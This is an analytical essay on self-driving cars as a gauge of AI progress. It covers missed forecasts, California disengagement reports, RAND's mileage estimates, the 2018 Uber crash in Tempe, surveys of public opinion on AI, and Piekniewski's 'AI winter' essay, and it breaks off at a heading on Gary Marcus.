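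It is harder to believe that Musk made his forecasts in good faith. In June 2015 he said full self-driving was three years away. In April 2017 he said that drivers would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years, and in November 2018 he expected full self-driving the next year. After several forecasts that proved too early, he should have allowed more time, but he kept allowing less. He may have thought each time that the last problem was nearly solved. In 2019 he told investors that he was sometimes late, "but I get it done".

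### The retreat, and who had been right

Other companies became more cautious in 2018 and 2019. *Driverless Cars Stall*, a review of 2019 by the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, traces the change to John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, who told a Wall Street Journal conference that self-driving cars would probably never drive in all conditions. According to Quartz, Ford's new chief executive, Jim Hackett, said in 2019 that the company had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles" and that its first version in 2021 would be significantly constrained. Lyft told prospective shareholders the same year that most of its rides would be autonomous by 2029, eight years later than Zimmer had forecast. Chris Urmson, who had left Google's project and now ran the start-up Aurora, expected the cars to spread slowly over 30 to 50 years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks soon used that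 estimate in an argument about human-level AI.

Krafcik ruled out level 5, which Waymo had not been promising. Hackett's admission was more damaging because Ford had promised only level 4 and now expected less from it. Readers who treated the two statements as equivalent would have overestimated how much Waymo's position had changed.

The same distinction helps in judging the sceptics. Gill Pratt of Toyota was right in 2017 that nobody was close to level 5, which contradicted Musk but not Ford or GM. The consulting firm McKinsey made a more precise forecast in a 2017 report quoted by Gizmodo Australia. It expected level 4 vehicles within about five years, at first only in particular places and uses, and warned that validating them could take years because engineers had to expose the systems to a large number of uncommon situations. That was close to what happened, and Ammann later gave a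 similar reason for Cruise's delay. In 2014 Travis Kalanick, who then ran Uber, called the driverless car a "multi-decade transition" and told his drivers that he would see them in 2035. Uber nevertheless went on to develop its own driverless cars, and sold the unit to Aurora in December 2020.

In July 2019, Bryan Salesky, who ran the Ford-backed self-driving company Argo AI, explained that forecasters had missed how often drivers meet "all kinds of crazy things on the road". He said cars that could go anywhere were still far off. Executives had stopped naming target years, but investors were still funding the cars. Volkswagen announced an investment in Argo at the time of Salesky's remarks, and Cruise had raised $7.25 billion in the year before it gave up its target date.

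## Road tests in public and the fatal crash in Tempe, 2018

California required every company with a permit to test self-driving cars to report each year to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) how many miles its cars had driven themselves on public roads and how often the self-driving system had disengaged. These reports were public, and few other uses of AI had a similar record. Companies that sold translation or photo search, for example, did not have to report how often their software failed.

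### The disengagement reports

The California DMV (2026), which still publishes the reports, describes the safety drivers' reasons for taking over broadly, as "technical failure or other concerns". For the year that ended in November 2018, 48 companies filed reports. The Robot Report, a trade news site, compiled the figures, including these three:

| Company | Miles driven, 2018 | Miles per disengagement, 2017 | Miles per disengagement, 2018 |
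|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 1,271,587 | 5,596 | 11,017 |
| GM Cruise | 447,621 | 1,254 | 5,205 |
| Zoox, a start-up | 30,764 | 283 | 1,923 |

Apple did worst. Its cars disengaged every 1.1 miles, according to Digital Trends.

On these numbers, Waymo's cars were about ten thousand times as good as Apple's, which is hard to believe. The California DMV warned that the reports "are not intended to compare one company with another". Each company counted its own disengagements and judged which ones to report. The companies also drove on different roads, and Cruise's miles in San Francisco were probably harder than most.

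Counting disengagements can also reward the wrong behaviour. A company can report fewer by letting its system stay in control in riskier situations, while a more careful company, whose system hands over at the first doubt, will report more. The researchers Koopman and Osyk made this criticism, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, repeated it in its 2019 report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Jim McPherson, a lawyer quoted in Techwire, compared the companies' disengagement reports to a credit score based only on how much money someone spends.

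Reporters sometimes misread the figures, too. Gardner Business Media's *Waymo Fares Best in Self-Driving Vehicle Disengagement Report* listed 2,000 disengagements for Zoox, but Zoox's cars had driven about 2,000 miles per disengagement. The company's mileage implies only 16 disengagements that year, so a few more or fewer would have changed its rate a lot. Tesla, whose chief executive had made the boldest promises, told the state that it had tested no cars in autonomous mode on California's public roads in 2018.

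Still, people used the reports to judge progress. Axios' *By the numbers* (2019) called them "a proxy for how AV technology is progressing", but warned that comparisons between companies were dangerous. Comparing a company with itself a year earlier makes more sense, since its roads and its way of counting probably changed less. But even this did not tell outsiders when a product would be ready. Cruise's cars drove about four times as far between disengagements in 2018 as in 2017, yet Cruise missed its 2019 date for robotaxis.

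### How many miles would show that a car is safe

A disengagement is not a crash, so none of these figures showed whether the cars were safer than human drivers. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was safer. They started from the death rate on American roads, about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven.

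Suppose that a fleet is exactly as deadly as human drivers. Then the probability of a death in any one mile is p = 1.09 / 100,000,000, and the probability of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)^n. This gets smaller as n grows. Once it has fallen to 5%, a fleet with no deaths can claim with 95% confidence to be no worse than human drivers, because a more dangerous fleet would have had even less chance of such a record. So we need

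(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

The required distance is about 275 million miles without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the study, gives the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the same method would require about 435 million miles.

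Showing that self-driving cars are modestly safer than human drivers takes even more driving. RAND estimated that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the safer fleet about 44. A much smaller gap could plausibly be due to chance.

By the end of 2018 Waymo had driven ten million miles on public roads, less than 4% of what it needed to show that its cars were as safe as human drivers. The companies testing in California had together driven just over two million miles there that year, according to Smart Cities Dive. Ten million miles without a death would be weak evidence of safety, because a fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would still drive that far without one about a third of the time, compared with about 90% of the time for a fleet as safe as human drivers.

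One crash can kill several people, so the website Driverless Future redid RAND's calculation with fatal crashes instead of deaths and got 291 million miles rather than 275 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's estimates in the billions rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. Neither criticism changes RAND's results much. The 275 million figure does not use the bell curve, and with 44 deaths the bell curve is a reasonable approximation.

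A contributor to a mailing list on system safety raised a more basic problem in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. RAND's kind of calculation considers only a car's mileage, although no company would put a car on the road without many precautions. It would be more realistic to ask how much the road miles add to engineers' existing confidence. The contributor still considered the calculation useful, because companies were claiming great safety on far too little evidence. If anything, it favors the companies, since it assumes that the car and the roads stay the same, but developers keep changing their software.

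Ordinary crashes are much more common than deaths, so researchers can learn from them sooner. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues later took this approach in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), using crash reports from 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver. No company had close to that many driverless miles in 2018.

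### The last six seconds on Mill Avenue

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. The car belonged to Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, and Uber's software was driving it at about the 45 mph speed limit with a safety driver behind the wheel. The road was dry and had street lamps, but there was no crosswalk where Herzberg was crossing. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times.

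The NTSB reconstructed what happened from the car's logs and cameras:

| Seconds before impact | How the software labelled Herzberg | Where it expected her to go | What the car or the safety driver did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Not yet detected | No prediction | The safety driver looked down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | The car continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | No reaction to her |
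| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | No reaction to her |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | No reaction to her |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, switching several times | Nowhere, or along the left lane | No reaction to her |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | No reaction to her |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No reaction to her |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere | The car planned to steer around her |
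| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Steering around her was no longer possible, and a one-second pause began |
| About 1 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | The safety driver looked up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | The car sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | The safety driver turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

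The software used the labels to predict how objects would move. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, and it predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was. It could improve these predictions by using an object's earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. So it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road, although it continued to track her until the crash.

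At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have had to brake harder than 0.71 g (about seven-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity), a limit that Uber had set, to avoid the pedestrian. Police tests showed that the car could brake at about 0.92 g on that road. In such an emergency, Uber's software waited one second before braking while it checked the hazard again, and it did not warn the safety driver during that time. Uber called this "action suppression" and said it had introduced the pause because it worried that false alarms might make the car brake violently for no reason. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually.

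Removing the pause alone might not have helped Herzberg much. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum braking Uber allowed. It had 1.2 seconds before impact.

### Perception, design and oversight

The car's sensors detected Herzberg in time, with radar picking her up from about 350 feet away, and the system reported no faults. The perception software failed at classification, never labelling her as a pedestrian. The press also noticed this failure first. KPBS (2019), published before the NTSB met to determine the cause of the crash, began with the car's failure to recognise her as a jaywalking pedestrian.

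But a wrong label need not have been fatal. Uber's engineers had designed the software to discard an object's history when its label changed. They had also not designed it to account for a pedestrian's intention to cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it kept detecting the person and labelling them as a pedestrian. Uber had reason to expect jaywalkers, because its safety drivers routinely encountered them and trained for them.

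Uber also switched off the Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so these results may be too favourable. However, when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

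Uber's worry about false alarms explains the pause, but the Volvo system was off because it and Uber's system interfered with each other. *Blind Spot*, an item in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, oversimplified the crash by saying that Uber had disabled emergency steering and braking because they were known to behave erratically.

Uber relied on the safety driver to make up for these weaknesses. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put it. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no interaction then. The NTSB concluded an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The car's video shows Herzberg only in the last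 two seconds, which makes the crash look harder to avoid than it was. Investigators who visited at the same time of night found the street considerably brighter than in the video.

Uber should have anticipated this kind of inattention. Waymo and Ford had already encountered the problem, and the NTSB cites decades of research on what it calls automation complacency: the more reliable a system is, the worse people become at noticing when it fails. Yet about five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one so that it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including Cruise, used two people per car.

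Uber's cars had cameras pointed at the safety drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos. When they checked, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the company's ban on phones. Half lost their jobs, and the rest received more training. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in safety management. Uber's crash record may have encouraged this complacency. Its self-driving test cars had been involved in 37 crashes and other incidents in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's car.

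The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety procedures and oversight as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. I would give Uber's decisions more weight than this order suggests, because Uber knew its software would sometimes fail and had made one person responsible for catching the failures.

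### What the crash could show about deep learning

The 2018 essay that predicted an AI winter used the crash as evidence, so it matters how much of the blame belongs to deep learning. The NTSB's report does not specify what kind of model produced the labels. If it was a deep network, as was common for perception by then, the crash shows that a leading developer's network could go more than four seconds without settling on a label for a person crossing a lit road. This weakness is a general one, since a network can give different answers to slightly different views of the same thing.

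The rest of the failure came from explicit rules of the kind that engineers write by hand. Under these rules, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, waited one second before braking and ruled out braking that would only make a collision less severe. A defender of deep learning can therefore argue that the crash discredited Uber's engineering rather than deep learning, while a sceptic can answer that Uber needed the delay only because its perception software raised too many false alarms. Both are partly right. Better perception would have made the delay unnecessary, but Uber could also have coped with the perception it had by keeping the tracking history and a second person in the car.

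Uber later simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her. This is weak evidence that the problem was fixable, because Uber ran the test itself and already knew which case the software had to handle.

The crash is also a poor example for the argument that deep learning fails in rare situations, which *The Economist* illustrated with the example of a light aircraft on a busy road. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, noted that nearly 75% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and more than 70% happen between intersections. People pushing bicycles may have been unusual in Uber's training data, but pedestrians crossing dark roads away from crosswalks were among the most predictable dangers a car could meet.

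One death also cannot establish how dangerous the cars were. If all the companies together had driven 20 million test miles by then, one death would be well above the roughly 0.2 that human drivers would cause over that distance. But the 95% range for the true rate would run from about a ninth of the human rate to about 25 times it. The crash is even weaker evidence about software for translation or medical imaging, which does not have to make split-second safety decisions.

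### Uber's suspension and public opinion

Uber stopped its road tests everywhere the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state on 26 March, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing on 20 December on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at up to 25 mph. Each car carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second pause from its own software, and changed the software to keep an object's history when the object's label changed.

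The rest of the industry carried on after the crash. Waymo opened its paid service in the same month that Uber resumed testing on public roads. Pennsylvania issued new testing guidance in July 2018, and officials told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced it. Arizona, where Herzberg died, still had no special requirements for tests with a person in the car when the NTSB finished its report in November 2019.

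The effect on public opinion is harder to measure. AAA, the American motoring organisation, regularly asked drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car:

| Survey | Share who were afraid |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2025 | 61% |

AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) linked the ten-point rise in fear of self-driving vehicles between December and April to "high profile incidents". Fear rose most among millennials, from 49% to 64%, MIT Technology Review reported. A year after the crash, AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) found that fear had hardly fallen.

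The timing of the rise in fear fits the crash in Tempe, but the crash was not the only bad news. Insurance Journal (2018) noted that a Tesla driver had also died in California in March, and that GM had reported six crashes involving its self-driving cars the previous autumn. Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, also gave the figure for early 2017, when more people were afraid than after the crash. People may have been unusually optimistic in December 2017, so part of the rise may have been a return to normal.

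In later readings from Automotive Fleet and InsideEVs, fear rose by 13 points between 2022 and 2023, more than between the two surveys on either side of the Tempe crash. But AAA asked about riding in a self-driving car, and someone who was afraid of that in April 2018 might have thought no worse of AI in general.

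## What surveys and news coverage show about driving and AI

Two American surveys and several studies of newspaper coverage come closer than AAA's polls to testing the claim that the public around 2018 thought of AI mainly in terms of driving. They support only a weaker version of it. Almost everyone had heard of driverless cars, but many people did not consider them AI, and newspapers covered AI mainly as a business and technology story.

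### What people had heard of

In May 2017 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 4,135 adults about four kinds of automation. Smith and Anderson (2017), in *Automation in Everyday Life*, reported the answers:

| Scenario | Heard a lot | Heard a little | Heard nothing | Worried | Enthusiastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles | 35% | 59% | 6% | 54% | 40% |
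| Robots and computers doing many human jobs | 24% | 61% | 14% | 72% | 33% |
| A program that chooses job applicants with no human involved | 9% | 34% | 57% | 67% | 22% |
| A robot that lives with and cares for an older person | 6% | 29% | 65% | 47% | 44% |

Of those surveyed, 94% had heard something about driverless vehicles, and almost six times as many people had heard a lot about them as about robot caregivers. Job automation was the next most familiar topic, at 85%, and it worried far more people than driverless vehicles did. The two topics overlap, since 81% expected many professional drivers to lose their jobs to driverless vehicles.

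Driving's lead is partly a result of how Pew worded its questions. For vehicles, Pew asked about "the effort to develop driverless vehicles", which well-known companies were making in public. For the other scenarios, it asked whether people had come across an idea, which is easier to miss. Pew also left translation, voice assistants and game-playing programs out of its four scenarios. The survey therefore shows that driving was better known than three other kinds of automation, but not that it was better known than every other use of AI.

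Only about a third of people had heard a lot about the subject. The share was higher among men (44%) than women (26%), and among college graduates (43%) than people who had not gone beyond high school (25%). Two-thirds of those who had heard anything described what they had heard as a mix of good and bad.

### What people counted as AI

Pew asked about automation, while Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked about AI directly. YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for them in June 2018, less than three months after the crash in Tempe. Each respondent was given one of four terms at random (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and ticked which of ten technologies they thought used it. The researchers deliberately left the terms undefined. All ten technologies used AI or machine learning.

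| Technology | Share who said it uses AI (493 people) | Share who said it uses automation (513 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Social robots | 64% | 64% |
| Virtual assistants such as Siri | 63% | 67% |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56% | 68% |
| Smart speakers | 55% | 61% |
| Drones without a human controller | 53% | 65% |
| Industrial robots | 40% | 65% |
| Facebook photo tagging | 36% | 44% |
| Google Search | 36% | 52% |
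| Google Translate | 29% | 45% |
| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 28% | 45% |

Driverless cars came third among people asked about AI, behind social robots and virtual assistants. With 493 respondents, each percentage could be off by four or five points, so driverless cars may have beaten smart speakers and drones only by chance. Driverless cars came first only among people asked about automation. This survey suggests that if Americans had one main picture of AI in 2018, it was a talking machine rather than a driverless car.

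More than two in five respondents did not tick driverless cars as AI. Some of them were probably not paying attention, since even among respondents asked about robotics, only 68% ticked industrial robots. Zhang and Dafoe found that respondents who spent too little or too much time on the survey ticked fewer boxes, so the order of the technologies is more reliable than the percentages.

Photo tagging, search, translation and recommendations were at the bottom of the list. Most people did not think these used AI, although all of them were available on a phone. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that one reason may be the "AI effect", in which people stop calling something AI once it becomes commonplace. If that is right, the public's idea of AI leans towards things that do not work yet. People who judged AI by the examples that came to mind would have thought of the delayed driverless car and overlooked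 translation, which was already in daily use.

Zhang and Dafoe also asked how important it was for governments and companies to manage 13 challenges that AI might pose, and how likely each was to affect many people within ten years. Privacy, surveillance, cyber attacks and fake content online ranked highest. The safety of autonomous vehicles was in the next group, with biased hiring software and unemployment, and respondents thought it about 7% less likely than the top group to affect large numbers of people. The researchers note that the leading issues were getting wide media coverage at the time. Respondents thought every challenge except autonomous vehicles and data privacy was more likely to affect people around the world than Americans, so driving may have seemed more relevant to their own lives than most of the others.

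### What newspapers covered

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, searched five large newspapers for the phrase "artificial intelligence" between January 2009 and September 2018. They found 2,485 articles, most of them from the last three years of that period, and sampled 399 in proportion to each newspaper's and each year's share. Three trained coders recorded the topics, risks and benefits each sampled article discussed.

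Business and the economy was the main topic in 35% of the articles, science and technology in 24%, and politics and policy in 12%. The other categories were ethics, threats, science fiction, entertainment and education. Driving had no category, so the study gives no figure for its share of the coverage. A story about Waymo's taxis might have counted as business, technology or policy. The search phrase would also have missed any article about self-driving cars that never mentioned AI.

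Other researchers divided up the coverage differently, and driving does not stand out in their results either:

- Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022), in *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia*, used software that groups words which tend to occur together to sort articles on AI and automation in The New York Times and The Washington Post from 1985 to 2020. Work, art and education were the most prominent topics.
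- In CSET's *Contending Frames*, researchers at a Georgetown University policy centre searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four storylines they had chosen in advance. International competition over AI was the most common, ahead of killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work.
- According to *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), an analysis of four newspapers from 1977 to 2019 found fourteen major topics, including health care, jobs, the economy, and research and education.

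Chuan and colleagues found that the three risks newspapers raised most often were job losses, privacy and the technology's shortcomings. The shortcomings category could include cars that failed to recognise pedestrians, but it would also include a chatbot that gave foolish answers. Newspapers' attention to job losses and privacy is therefore better documented than their attention to driving. Driving can't be compared with AlphaGo or Watson in this way, because neither driving nor game-playing programs had their own category.

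Most of this research also depends on The New York Times. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) notes that the newspaper was the dominant source in six of the most comprehensive studies. It supplied more than half of the articles that Chuan and colleagues found. One reporter, Cade Metz, wrote over 200 of the 3,098 articles in another sample, which covered four British and American outlets over 11 years. A few journalists' choice of subject could change these results considerably. The research also largely leaves out local newspapers and television, where many Americans would have seen pictures of the Tempe crash.

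### Why driving was easy to notice

Newspapers may not have covered driving the most, but Pew's figures still need an explanation. Several features of driving together made it stand out.

People know driving from their own experience, and many drew on it when Pew asked why they would or would not ride in a driverless vehicle. A 55-year-old man described how frightened he was to let go of the wheel while test-driving a Tesla, and a 43-year-old man wrote, "I don't even like being a passenger in a driverful car." But being familiar with a task does not ensure that people have heard about its automation. Most adults have applied for a job, yet 57% had heard nothing about software that chooses applicants.

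Hiring software is also less visible than self-driving cars. A rejected applicant usually can't tell whether a program or a person turned her down, but passers-by can see that a car has nobody at the wheel or has stopped for no apparent reason. Pew Research Center's *Americans' attitudes toward driverless vehicles*, a chapter of the same report, ranks the cars among the most visible examples of automation in daily life.

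Like bad translations, driving mistakes are easy to spot, but they can also kill. Of the 56% who told Pew they would not ride in a driverless vehicle, 42% did not trust the technology or did not want to give up control in a potentially life-or-death situation, and another 30% mentioned safety. Some who did want to ride also cited safety, because a computer does not drink or lose its temper. Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, later found a similar concern among 690 local officials in the United States, who supported autonomous vehicles more than autonomous surgery but worried more about the vehicles' safety. The researchers' explanation is that failed surgery harms only the patient, while a crash can also harm pedestrians and other drivers.

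Finally, driving kept producing events for the news to cover. Chuan and colleagues found that 61% of the articles in their sample presented AI through a particular event, example or case, and only 27% through a broader theme. American newspapers quoted business people more often than any other source, in 65% of the articles. Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* found much the same pattern in eight months of reporting by six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of those articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Self-driving companies supplied plenty of these stories by announcing new test cities, orders for thousands of cars and launch dates, and crashes made news too.

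Robot caregivers show that public attention depends on events as well as on the task itself. Caring for an old person is a familiar task, its failures are visible, and a life may depend on it. But there were hardly any robot caregivers in 2017, so reporters had little to cover, and 65% of Pew's respondents had heard nothing about them.

This explanation fits the survey results, but researchers have not tested it, for example by varying one feature of a technology while keeping the others the same. Fields can also get attention in other ways. AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol drew attention even though few Western readers play Go and nobody's safety depended on the result. The match had a fixed date, a famous human opponent and a clear winner, so a well-staged event can apparently make up for unfamiliarity and a lack of danger.

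### From a familiar example to a yardstick

People used driving as a measure of AI progress only if news about self-driving cars changed what they expected of other kinds of AI. Neither Pew nor Zhang and Dafoe asked whether it did. Researchers could have tested this by showing half of their respondents a report on a successful robotaxi service and the other half a report on a crash, then asking everyone how soon computers would diagnose diseases reliably. A difference between the two groups would have been evidence that people generalised from driving.

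The existing survey answers give only a hint that people did not judge AI by driving. In Pew's survey, 9% expected most vehicles on the road to be driverless within ten years, and 56% thought it would take between 10 and 49 years. A year later, the median respondent in Zhang and Dafoe's survey saw a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical human. If people had judged AI by driving, they should not have expected machines that could do almost everything to arrive sooner than mostly driverless roads.

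The two questions are not directly comparable, though. Replacing most of the cars on the road takes many years even when the technology works, while the question about general AI asked only about its development. The surveys also had different respondents, and people asked an unfamiliar question about probabilities may choose answers near the middle of the scale. So this is weak evidence against the yardstick, but neither survey has stronger evidence in its favour.

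Many people knew too little about AI to use driving as a measure of it. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2017 poll in which nearly half of Americans said they were unfamiliar with AI. In a Pew survey the same year, only 6% of respondents had heard nothing about driverless vehicles. Unless the two samples differed greatly, a large share of the public had heard of the cars but knew little about AI.

Academics gave driving more weight. Horowitz and Kahn describe autonomous vehicles as the most explored area in research on attitudes to adopting AI. This is one reason there are so many figures on public opinion about self-driving cars, and why it is easy to overestimate how much the cars mattered to everyone else. The clearest evidence that people judged AI by its progress in driving comes from writers who explicitly drew conclusions about AI from self-driving cars, as the essay predicting an AI winter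 did in 2018 and *The Economist* did in 2019.

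## The 2018 essay that read an AI winter from self-driving cars

In the spring of 2018, Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher at the 3D measurement equipment maker Koh Young, wrote a blog post called *AI winter is well on its way* (2018), which went viral. He admitted that AI still looked healthy on the surface, since the field's main conference was oversold and Elon Musk was still promising self-driving cars. But Piekniewski thought this optimistic story was starting to break down, most visibly in autonomous driving. The technology news site VentureBeat (2018) republished an edited version of the essay.

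### Fading enthusiasm and the limits of scale

Piekniewski thought leading researchers were losing their enthusiasm, based on indirect evidence that he compared to body language. Andrew Ng, who had led AI work at Google and Baidu, had tweeted 0.802 times a day in 2016 but only 0.263 times a day in the first months of 2018. Other researchers were touring Canada and France to secure government grants. Yann LeCun had stopped running Facebook's AI research lab to become the company's chief AI scientist. Piekniewski inferred that big companies' interest in this research was declining.

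These signs are weak. By Piekniewski's own count, Ng tweeted less in 2015, in the middle of the boom, than in 2013 or 2014. SiliconANGLE's *AI research guru Yann LeCun shifts role at Facebook* (2018) also described LeCun as stepping down for a replacement, Jérôme Pesenti. But according to Analytics India Magazine's *Why Did Facebook Shake Up Its AI Research Team?*, Pesenti was taking a new post, vice-president of AI, above both the research lab and the group that put AI into products. Facebook probably would not have created that post if it were losing interest in AI.

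Piekniewski's argument about scale was more substantial. Enthusiasts claimed that deep learning kept improving as researchers gave it more computing power. He tested this claim against a graph from the AI company OpenAI of the computing power used to train well-known systems since AlexNet, the image classifier that started the deep learning boom in 2012. He argued that image classifiers had stopped improving much at about 100 times AlexNet's computing power. The largest projects on the graph were game-playing programs such as AlphaGo Zero, and these generated their own training data by playing. He concluded that extra computing power helps little without ten times as much data, and that in practice only simulated games could supply it.

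This argument had two gaps. Piekniewski thought AlexNet had essentially solved the standard image test, but a nearly solved test cannot show whether larger networks are improving at other tasks. He also noted that machine translation was using all the computing power available, but did not consider that text might be another large source of data.

### The driving evidence

Piekniewski called driving "by far the biggest blow to deep learning fame". He began with Nvidia's end-to-end approach. In California's latest reports at the time, cars with Nvidia's equipment could not drive ten miles without a disengagement. But Nvidia was among the weakest competitors he could have chosen, as Waymo's cars drove more than 500 times as far between disengagements that year.

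He had discussed Waymo in a separate post that February, *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2018 update*, where he wrote that progress appeared to be "plateauing", though he admitted that one or two data points made this a weak trend. He estimated that cars disengaged roughly a hundred times as often as human drivers crashed, so they would still be ten times worse even if only one disengagement in ten would have led to a crash. He also argued that the fair comparison was with a sober driver, since leaving out drunk driving cuts the human death rate by at least half. He thought most of the remaining disengagements came from unusual situations that better sensors could not solve.

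The plateau ended the next year, when Waymo and Cruise both improved sharply. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) judged that only their figures suggested real capability. Piekniewski (2020), in *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2020 update*, admitted that companies could game the numbers, but used them because they were the only official ones. Doubts about their reliability apply to the plateau as much as to the later improvement.

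Piekniewski next cited Tesla's missed coast-to-coast drive. Musk said in February 2018 that Tesla could have done it, but only with specialised code for that one route. He expected the neural networks to improve slowly for a while and then very suddenly. Piekniewski replied that he saw no such exponential progress in OpenAI's graph or in the disengagement reports of almost any big company. He also repeated a rumour that Tesla could not complete the trip without about 30 disengagements. The missed drive discredits Musk's forecast, but it is weaker evidence about deep learning, because nobody outside Tesla knew how close the company had come.

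Piekniewski gave most weight to the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. He found it striking that Uber's software had spent seconds classifying her instead of avoiding her. He argued that human drivers brake or swerve by reflex and only afterwards put into words what they saw. Engineers mostly train networks on things that people can name, so the networks do not learn these reflexes. As a remedy, he proposed a network that predicts everything it is about to see, and he was developing one himself, the Predictive Vision Model.

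His criticism of the crash holds up well. A car does not need to identify an obstacle as a bicycle or a pedestrian before it brakes. But engineers can fix this problem without a new kind of AI, by changing hand-written rules like Uber's so that the car brakes for anything in its way.

### The step from driving to AI in general

Piekniewski assumed, without saying so, that deep learning must be stalling in general because it was failing at driving, its most visible real-world use. That conclusion follows only if deep learning caused the failures and its other uses are hard in the same way as driving.

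Piekniewski supported the second condition only by describing driving as a real-world application of the technology. Nine days later, in *AI winter addendum* (2018), a reply to his critics, he granted that deep learning already had other real applications in image search and speech recognition, which tolerate far more errors than driving does.

Self-driving cars could be late whether or not the rest of AI was stalling, but much of the essay does not depend on linking the two. Neither the argument about scale, which rests on image recognition, nor the research papers he listed in the addendum depend on self-driving cars. In one paper, image classifiers did noticeably worse on a new set of pictures that researchers had chosen to resemble the old one. Another showed that changing a single pixel can fool a network. These papers are good evidence that networks were unreliable, but not that they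 had stopped improving.

In the addendum, Piekniewski also made a different argument for a winter, which does not assume that driving is representative of AI. He claimed that investors had put more money into self-driving cars than into any other use of AI, and that cars were the use least likely to work. If investors lost money on them, they might pull out of AI altogether, even if deep learning was doing well elsewhere. He therefore dismissed the objection that AI was already profitable, because a winter depends on whether returns match what investors expect. He also predicted that every death caused by a self-driving car would halve the number of venture capitalists likely to invest in AI.

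This argument is better than the one in the essay, because investors can panic about a whole field after one bad case. But it depends on investors treating self-driving cars and other AI companies as a single investment. Piekniewski gave no figures for how much of the money in AI had gone to cars.

### Gary Marcus and the press

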